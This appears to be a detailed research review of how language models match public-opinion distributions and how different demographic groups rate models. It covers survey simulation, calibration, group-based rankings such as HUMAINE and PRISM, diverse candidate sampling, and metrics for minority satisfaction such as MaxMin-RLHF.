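r = average variance of one person's answer / model's mean squared error

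On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, matched the spread of opinion as closely as a poll of 23 respondents would. For a question that splits people 60–40, a poll of that size has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Guessing equal shares for every option did as well as a poll of 4. On 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, which no model could have seen in training, the models did as well as polls of between 7 and 49 respondents. Most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. On Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, two surveys of regions with less presence online, even the best model did no better than a poll of 17.

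Checking one model against another gives little protection against error. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models raised the total only from 23 respondents to 25.

### Correcting the output or retraining the model

If a model's answers are predictably overconfident, researchers may be able to correct them afterwards. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models and three surveys in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. Suppose a model assigns shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 to the four options for a question about trust in doctors, while people's real shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. Each pair of numbers, such as 0.6 and 0.25, becomes a training example for a regression that predicts the human share from the model's. The researchers then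 apply the regression to new questions and rescale its output to sum to one.

This calibration raised alignment scores in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, by 16.3 points out of 100 on average. But it made the match worse for some groups. The gains were largest where the model's raw output scored lowest. Across the five leading models, with no group named in the prompt, calibration raised the score for repeated sampling from 64.0 to 84.6 and the score for stated percentages from 80.1 to 85.1.

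Some of the improvement may have little to do with opinion. On the World Values Survey, again with no group named, nine of the 15 calibrated scores were exactly 80.3, although they came from different models and methods. A regression that ignored the model's output would produce this pattern, because it would return the same number for every option, and rescaling would turn those numbers into equal shares. If so, calibration raised the alignment score by replacing overconfident answers with uninformative ones.

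Jo's training experiment points to the same conclusion. Jo tuned a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on OpinionQA. Training moved the probability the model gave each option towards the share of people who chose it, instead of teaching the model a single correct answer. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting only the temperature, with one setting for all questions, lowered it to 0.17. So just making the model less confident achieved more than half of the improvement, though training reduced the distance further.

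Jo found that the training transferred better between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions, than between unrelated ones. Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo trained the model separately on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions like "Besides books, name something people read". On unseen questions, the average total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, and for a fifth of them the model still produced no answer that people had given. The model also lost some of its ability to write creatively after this training. A model this small may be unusually easy to damage, but the result is a reason to test a model's other abilities after training it to match opinion.

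### What a single distance hides

A model can match the spread of opinion in a whole population while matching every group within it badly. For the model that swapped the opinions of two equally sized groups, the total variation distance is 0 overall but 0.6 for each group.

Researchers who report distances by group have to decide how to combine them. Weighting groups by size favours large groups, while equal weights give a group of 50 respondents as much influence as a group of 5,000. Reporting only the group the model matches worst highlights the most serious failure, but that group's distance may also be the least certain.

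A small distance can also hide a missing view. Suppose people's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is 0.1, but the model never gives an opinion that one person in ten holds. A second model with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is also off by 0.1, though it gives all three opinions. Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two cases better, at 0.057 for the first model and 0.010 for the second. But 0.057 is still small on a scale that ends at 1, and it would be hard to notice in an average over hundreds of questions. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately.

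### Testing whether steering works

To get the opinions of a group, researchers usually steer the model, for example by telling it to answer as a Republican. A change in its answers doesn't show that the steering worked, since the model may have moved towards a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing two distances:

Improvement = distance from default answers to the group's real answers − distance from steered answers to the group's real answers

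Suppose 40% of a group support a policy. The model expresses support 60% of the time by default and 10% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moves it in the right direction but too far, so its error grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and the improvement is −0.1. Wu and Bodhwani add that a good result should hold when the instruction is reworded. Steering should also barely change the answers to questions on which the group doesn't differ from other people, which is a useful check for stereotypes.

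Naming the group often makes very little difference. In Kambhatla and colleagues' tests, it changed the average alignment score of the five leading models by 0 to 2.3 points, depending on how the researchers obtained the distribution.

Giving a model much more detail about each person doesn't solve the problem either. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports on a test in which Pew Research Center researchers compared high-quality polls with the answers of "digital twins", simulated respondents based on profile information about people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic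 Survey Data* (2026) describes a reproduction of three American Trends Panel questionnaires in which the simulated shares differed from the real ones by an average of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts that improve predictions for individuals can make the simulated distribution of opinion less accurate. This can happen in the student-loan example, where predicting the majority's answer for everyone is right more often than drawing answers at random in the proportions 60 and 40, but makes the simulated population unanimous.

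Models tend to underestimate how many people lack a firm opinion. On a question about whether vaccines are safe, 26% of respondents chose the neutral option, which the models almost never predicted. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted more scepticism than respondents expressed. The paper also cites a comparison in which people answered "not sure" 16% of the time and synthetic respondents only 4%.

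### Can a model beat the survey average?

Improving on a model's default answers shows little if those answers are poor. A harder test is whether the model describes a group better than the survey's overall average does. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) applied this test to three leading models, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime and employment. The models answered as people of a given sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment status. Their answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer.

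When groups differ little, the survey average is hard for a model to beat as an estimate of a group's opinion. If 50% of all respondents and 55% of a group support a policy, the average is off by only 5 points for that group, and a model has to come closer than that to be useful. But calculating the average requires a real survey, which someone using a model in place of one won't have.

Ratto found that the errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The direction of the errors was hard to predict. Models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The models tended to erase differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, so a planner who relied on the simulation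 could miss people who lack a service.

Bang and colleagues' results are more favourable to the newest models. They used 246 questions from weekly US polls, with results for twenty groups defined by demographics, party, ideology or 2024 vote. For each source of information, the table shows how many members of a group one would have to poll to estimate the group's answers equally accurately, and the equivalent error for a question that splits people 60–40.

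| Source | Worth in group members | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The overall poll result, used for every group | 15 | 13 points |
| The strongest model alone | 27 | 9 points |
| The strongest model, given the overall result | 163 | 4 points |

In Bang and colleagues' study, the strongest model did beat the average. One likely reason is that the groups included Democrats and Republicans, whose disagreements are large and well documented, while Ratto looked only at demographic groups. The methods also differed, since Ratto had models take on personas and Bang and colleagues had them estimate percentages.

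The jump from 27 to 163 suggests that much of a model's error about a group is error about the whole population. If the model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points among both women and men, knowing the real overall level of support lets it correct both estimates. It then only has to estimate the difference between the groups, which it can apparently do fairly well for the groups in these polls.

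### Flattened and exaggerated differences

Some uses depend on the differences themselves, for instance a comparison of values across countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, designed a measure for this. For each question, they average the countries' distributions, giving each country equal weight, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every country and that average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence. They compute it once for simulated respondents and once for real ones:

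Cultural Divergence Preservation = simulated divergence / human divergence

A value of 100% means the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Lower values mean the simulated differences are too small (flattening), and higher values mean they are too large (caricature).

Chae and colleagues tested four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used six questions about values for six countries and a personality test for three. They simulated 300 people per country and varied what the prompt said about each person.

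| Information in the prompt | Divergence preserved |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| Country, and a profile expanded from a one-line description | 44–99% |
| Country, and a profile assembled from many random traits | 14–59% |

Models given only a person's country produced national caricatures. Adding random traits reduced the differences between countries, partly because the researchers drew the traits from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar personalities and lifestyles from the start. This method erased the most national difference but scored best on the usual distance measures in most tests, so a researcher choosing a method by those scores would usually have picked it.

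Chae and colleagues showed how this can happen by replacing every country's real distribution in the human data with the average of all the countries, which removed all national differences. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the typical model's error on the values questions, and 2.3% on the personality test. Models' ordinary errors are so much larger than the differences between countries that an average distance barely changes when those differences are lost. The same imbalance probably helps explain why Ratto's models did worse than the survey average.

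The measure captures only the size of the differences. The two reversed groups in the example would score a perfect 100%, because they are still equally far apart. One of the small models preserved 99% of the divergence between countries, but its answers were further from the human answers than those of most other combinations tested. Chae and colleagues therefore say that researchers should not use the measure as a general quality score. The measure also can't separate culture from translation or from national habits in answering surveys.

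### Simulating people and serving them

A simulation of a population has to include its mistakes, indecision and indifference, but a model that serves that population usually shouldn't reproduce them. To match the survey on vaccine safety, a model would have to take a neutral position in about a quarter of its answers. That would make the simulated poll more accurate, but it wouldn't help a parent who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe.

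Even when no answer is correct, matching how often people choose each answer doesn't necessarily please them, as the student-loan example showed. A model that could infer which answer a user prefers, or ask, would please more users than one that picked answers at random to match the 60–40 split.

Surveys also record people's opinions about issues, not which answers they prefer. The high ratings for two-sided answers in Stray and colleagues' study suggest that someone who wants more car-free streets may still want to hear the case against them.

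Wu and Bodhwani point out that some systems may depart from the survey frequencies on purpose. A tool for public deliberation might give neglected arguments more space than their share of supporters would warrant, and a developer concerned with fairness might put the worst-served group first. Both approaches would still require accurate figures showing which arguments have few supporters and what each group thinks.

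Accurate figures are also useful to users. A model can tell someone that about 54% of Americans in a survey called education spending a top priority, without giving that answer itself 54% of the time. Researchers must show that person the reply and ask them whether they think it is good.

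## How do different groups rate the same models?

In direct evaluation, people from known groups talk to models and judge the answers they get. This doesn't require a list of views or an opinion survey. Researchers can rank the models separately for each group and see where the rankings differ.

### Two models, one conversation

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. The study recruited people in 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each person belongs to several of these groups.

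Participants picked their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. Each message went to both models. This keeps the two conversations comparable, although a follow-up question prompted by one model's answer may fit the other's poorly. Participants then chose one model or a tie on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning;
- communication style and presentation;
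- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness;
- trust, ethics and safety;
- overall winner.

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, many of which were correlated. The five judgments still overlap heavily. *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific's June 2026 update, reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in them. Someone who likes a model overall tends to rate it higher on everything else.

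### From votes to a ranking

Petrova and colleagues converted the votes into scores with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties, so Davidson's version adds a third outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant, ν sets how readily people call a tie on a given dimension, and Z = e^η + e^−η + ν makes the three probabilities sum to one. The table uses η = 0.5 and compares two values of ν, one at which equal models would tie 10% of the time and one at which they would tie 65% of the time.

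| ν | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 3.71 | 28% | 62% | 10% |

A wins about 2.7 times as often as B in both rows. But HUMAINE's final score counts a tie as half a win, so frequent ties push all the scores towards the middle. A averages 0.71 points per comparison in the first row and only 0.59 in the second.

The advantage η has two parts, the models' general skill and their appeal to the participant's groups:

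η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

Each model has an adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. The formula adds the three that apply to a participant and divides the sum by √3, which keeps it on about the same scale as a single adjustment.

"Hierarchical" refers to how the groups share information. Suppose a model does unusually well among Asian participants in the UK. If ethnic groups otherwise differ little in their judgments, the method attributes most of this result to chance and shrinks the adjustment towards zero. If they differ a lot, it keeps more of the adjustment. This makes extreme estimates for small groups less likely, but it can understate a small group's unusual preferences. The method starts by assuming that differences are small. Before any data are included, a typical adjustment would raise a model's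 chance of winning a decisive vote from 50% to only about 52%.

Adding the adjustments also assumes that age affects people's judgments in the same way whatever their politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption for how often people call ties. Particular combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The largest figure was for politics and ethnicity in the UK, but part of it is probably noise because some combinations had very few observations (only 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK). Whether combinations of traits also change which model people prefer remains untested.

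### Reweighting to the census

HUMAINE recruited groups of similar size, but those groups make up different shares of the population. To estimate a national ranking, Petrova and colleagues weighted each group's adjustments by its share of the census population, a technique called post-stratification.

In an invented example that considers only age, Model X has a baseline skill of 0.50 and appeals to young people, while Model Y has a baseline skill of 0.45 and appeals to old people.

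| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of adults | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Adjustment for X | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Adjustment for Y | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

Among participants, each model's adjustments cancel out and X leads. Among adults, X's average adjustment is 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.3 = −0.06, or about −0.035 after dividing by √3. Y's is +0.035 after the same division. That puts X at 0.465 and Y at 0.485, so Y leads.

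Post-stratification corrects for the sizes of the groups but not for unrepresentative sampling within them. People over 55 who take paid studies online stand in for everyone over 55, including those who have never used a chatbot. HUMAINE also didn't stratify by gender, education or income. Weighting by size gives large groups more influence over the overall ranking, so a small group's preferences have to be read from its own ranking.

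### How far the rankings move

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, many models were statistically indistinguishable.

Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants.

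A slight change in taste can produce these shifts, moving a model several places when a dozen have nearly equal scores. An earlier paper on the project, *HUMAINE* (2025), noted that the group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It also described political disagreement as lower than ethnic disagreement, the reverse of the order in the later paper, so the small gap between those two figures probably means little.

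By June 2026 the project covered 51 models, and some of their rankings differed by country. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's flagship Qwen ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific found that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments, so a gap between two groups' rankings reveals little about what any one member wants.

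The gaps could also arise because participants chose what to talk about. A model that is good at cooking questions will do well in any group that asks a lot of them, so the age difference could come partly from different questions rather than different tastes. The rankings by age don't separate these two explanations.

### What a tie may mean

People called a tie in about 10% of comparisons when choosing the overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues summarize this on Prolific's website as people finding it much harder to say which model they trust than which one won. That may be right, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

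The ties have three possible explanations, and only the first would be good news about the models. First, the models may have been about equally trustworthy. Second, the conversations may have given participants no way to judge trustworthiness. Nearly three quarters were requests for information, and sports and cooking were among the most common subjects. Someone who asked two models for a soup recipe has little basis for comparing their ethics, and the form offered no "not applicable" option. Third, the models may have differed, but participants couldn't tell. Most people who ask a medical question don't know enough to notice that one of two fluent answers is unreliable.

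The ties also leave little data for comparing groups. The smallest group made 1,848 comparisons. If 65% of them were ties on trust, about 650 decisive votes remain, spread over 378 possible pairs of models.

Ties on the overall winner are less common but still hard to interpret. The rate was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that separate models for younger people matter less to older people. Older participants may also just be more willing to call a close comparison a tie.

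Davidson's formula makes ties most likely between equally good models, so every tie pulls the two models' estimated skills together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that ties show models to be similar in skill. The researchers studied about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models. Between 30% and 40% of votes there are draws. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 had rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. They were about equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system. The study didn't test Davidson's formula or include HUMAINE's participants. But if a tie often means that both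 models answered an easy question correctly, a group that asks easier questions will seem to see less difference between models than it would on harder ones.

### The company behind HUMAINE

The HUMAINE paper's three authors all work at Prolific, which sells AI developers and researchers access to study participants. In a company review of the year, Sinha (2025) lists HUMAINE among the things Prolific built and notes that leading AI laboratories use Prolific's participants to evaluate their models. The company therefore benefits if developers follow the paper's recommendation to use large, demographically balanced samples of people.

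This doesn't make the results wrong. Prolific has published the votes, so others can refit the rankings. Its finding that demographics explain so little also goes against its commercial interest, since it sells demographically balanced samples. But it hasn't released the conversations, so outsiders can't check, for instance, how many of the ties on trust came from chats about recipes.

### PRISM and the choice of raters

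*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of OvertonBench's everyday questions, contains 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Before talking to a model, participants completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a model should behave. PRISM links each rating to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can study what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone else.

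Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100. A slider can show that someone disliked every answer, which HUMAINE's three buttons cannot. But people may use the slider differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

The models' ranking changed depending on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Some may come from what people chose to talk about. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and the ranking differed between controversial subjects and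 ordinary requests. But when Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, people still disagreed about the answers.

They then ran an experiment on the US and UK samples, which roughly matched each country's census. They drew a set of raters, picked the model those raters rated highest on average, and calculated how everyone else had rated it. They repeated this many times with sets of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, and with sets of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

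Smaller sets of raters were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US, sets of only men also picked worse models for the population than representative sets did. Sets of 100 white people, however, picked models that the US population rated at least as highly as those picked by representative sets, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have seen no reason to recruit non-white raters.

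No choice of raters could have pleased everyone. When the four answers included one from the most popular model in the US sample, raters there picked it as their favourite 45% of the time. Chance alone would give 25%, but raters still preferred a different answer more than half the time.

PRISM tested models from 2023, and its participants all spoke English, but the logic of the experiment doesn't depend on the choice of models.

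### Training on one group's ratings

Raters can influence what users get by choosing among finished models, and their ratings can also shape the model itself. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whose ratings developers use. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from an older open model without safety training, so many were objectionable. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time.

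Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the average rating.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants. The copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained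 on Black participants'.

These effects are consistent but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Members of each group also disagreed a lot among themselves, with agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

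GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models by its own standard, which counted toxicity as bad. The scores show that training on different groups' ratings leads to different behaviour, but not whether men prefer the model trained on men's ratings, because nobody asked them. Members of a group would have to rate the trained model to show whether training on their ratings serves them.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining conflicting ratings.

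| Training data | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 24.2 |
| Average rating per answer | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's score per answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. The table supports this only in part. Averaging also removes the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Both methods may have beaten majority voting because they keep the strength of people's judgments. The poor result for unanimous answers has a simpler explanation, since only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would have qualified.

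Groups don't always differ this much. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose between original answers to adversarial prompts and versions edited to reduce harm. They preferred the edited version 66.8% of the time, and location, language and experience had no significant effect on that preference. Whether groups disagree in a study depends partly on which answers they compare.

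### Answers that nobody shows

People can only choose among the answers they are shown. If every model falls short for a group in the same way, the group's members still have to pick a winner, and their votes will look like those of people the models serve well.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One person would like an answer that draws on their faith, while another would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the religious user may pick the warmest or the best written. The dataset then records a preference about style, and a reward model trained on it learns nothing about the user's preference for a religious answer.

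To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared what people want with what models write. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three so that two represented opposite values and the third a balance between them.

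Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. An answer scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it favored traditional or survival values. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose.

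Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and an LLM judge placed their answers on the same dimensions. People in every country were spread widely around the middle, while nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive in English. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. People's preferences differed little between countries. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same country, so comparing national averages would have missed it.

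Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English answers match the preferences of only 41% of people. This rough figure is the share of people who score at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

- Each person's position rests on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each. Even people who picked among the three prepared answers at random would spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models answered all the prompts, so their scores vary less by chance.
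- The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. This removes some of the clearest evidence that people were happy with what models already write.

Neither problem explains why the models lean to one side while people centre on the middle, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

### Asking for different answers

Developers usually build a candidate set by independently sampling several answers to the same question from one or more models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a set of four answers produced this way contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4% (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). An annotator would need to read about 22 answers to have a 60% chance of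 seeing a traditional one.

Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways. Using many models helps little if they all lean the same way.

The researchers' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to write four answers together and tell it that these should "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. So the models could already write these answers but rarely did so without being asked for diversity.

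The researchers built three versions of a dataset from PRISM's opening prompts to test whether this changes what training can teach. One used ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, one used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one used deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3. An LLM judge labelled which answer in each pair better fit one chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then used each dataset to steer two Llama models towards that value, by showing them examples or by training them.

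Models trained with ordinary candidate answers, including answers generated independently by 21 models, expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original models in only slightly more than half of comparisons. The share rose to roughly 70% to 90% when the candidates came from a single model asked to make its answers different from one another.

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that this is fair because the judge's errors affect all three datasets, and they are probably right for comparing candidate sets. But the judge applied a single value consistently, whereas real annotators also care about length, tone and accuracy. The experiment shows that the usual candidates contain too little information about these values, but not how much a model would learn from real people's votes on better candidates.

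The researchers also used their method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, from a separate set of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different answers and one ordinary one. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see directly how people disagree about them. In PRISM, each prompt has one rater, so different ratings may simply reflect different questions.

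When a model is prompted for diverse values, the range of values still depends on the model, and 40% of the sets produced this way had no traditional answer. People can also supply the missing answers themselves. In a pilot before the main survey, about 200 people in each country could describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them. The researchers used these descriptions to decide which values the main survey should cover.

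## How is the satisfaction of minorities measured?

Even when every group has seen answers it likes, researchers still have to combine the groups' ratings into one verdict on a model. Suppose each group's satisfaction is a number from 0 to 1. Four summaries are common:

- The person-weighted average counts every person equally, so large groups have more influence.
- The group-weighted average counts every group equally, whatever its size.
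- Worst-group satisfaction is the average satisfaction of the least satisfied group.
- The gap is the difference between the most and least satisfied groups.

The table compares two models that serve a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Minority's satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Person-weighted average | 0.78 | 0.74 |
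| Group-weighted average | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Worst-group satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gap | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Model A's person-weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which is higher than Model B's. Its group-weighted average is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, which is lower than Model B's. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the choice of average. The gap between the groups' scores is unreliable as a measure on its own, because a model that scored 0.3 with both groups would have the best possible gap, 0.

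The same problem appears with real ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the models that white raters chose suited the US population well on average but left non-white participants worse off. The formula for the person-weighted average also works only if each person belongs to exactly one group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that it therefore fails for overlapping groups, such as age bands and ethnic groups.

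Many published averages give equal weight to each comparison rather than each person, so whoever contributed the most data counts most. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tuned a small Llama model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable the model made the answers annotators preferred than the ones they rejected. Education groups with few annotators tended to fall below both the average over comparisons and the average over groups. Each test set had only 425 comparisons, so the figures for the smallest groups are rough. All the figures are based on the model's probabilities, not on annotators' reported satisfaction.

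### From the worst-off person to the worst-off group

The idea of judging a model by its least satisfied group comes from social choice theory, specifically the egalitarian principle of judging an arrangement by its worst-off member. The economist Amartya Sen stated this principle for individuals, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies his version to groups, using a two-stage method.

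In the first stage, the researchers decide how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each. They assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refit each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. In the second stage, they tune the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest predicted reward and adjusting the language model to raise it.

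The second stage compares rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's reward model leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged, but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The method therefore needs a convention for where zero lies, which people's votes don't determine.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well a single reward model represents a minority's preferences. They had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices. The last column weights those results by group size.

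| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Group-weighted average | Person-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the reward model agreed with the minority less often than chance. The person-weighted average was almost the same as at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed this.

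The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF solves the problem is weaker. GPT-4 also judged the tuned models, comparing their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, it judged the MaxMin model's answers better for the minority 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for a model trained on a 10:1 mix. But the MaxMin model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Its win rate for the same groups was only 2 to 8 points higher than that of an ordinary model trained on an equal mix, and a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. In a smaller test with GPT-2, the minority did make up only 20% of the data. The minority wanted short film reviews and the majority wanted positive ones, and the MaxMin model's reviews were both, as measured by software that scored length and sentiment.

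### When the minority is very small

A reward model trained only on a small group's choices has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served them worse as their share of the data shrank. Their alternative learns a few shared traits, such as a taste for brevity, from everyone's choices, then gives each group its own weights on those traits.

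The groups in this study were simulated too. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For school maths problems, the majority's score gave 80% weight to brevity and 20% to correctness, and the minority's gave 80% to detailed, Socratic explanation and 20% to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true scoring formulas reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

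| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

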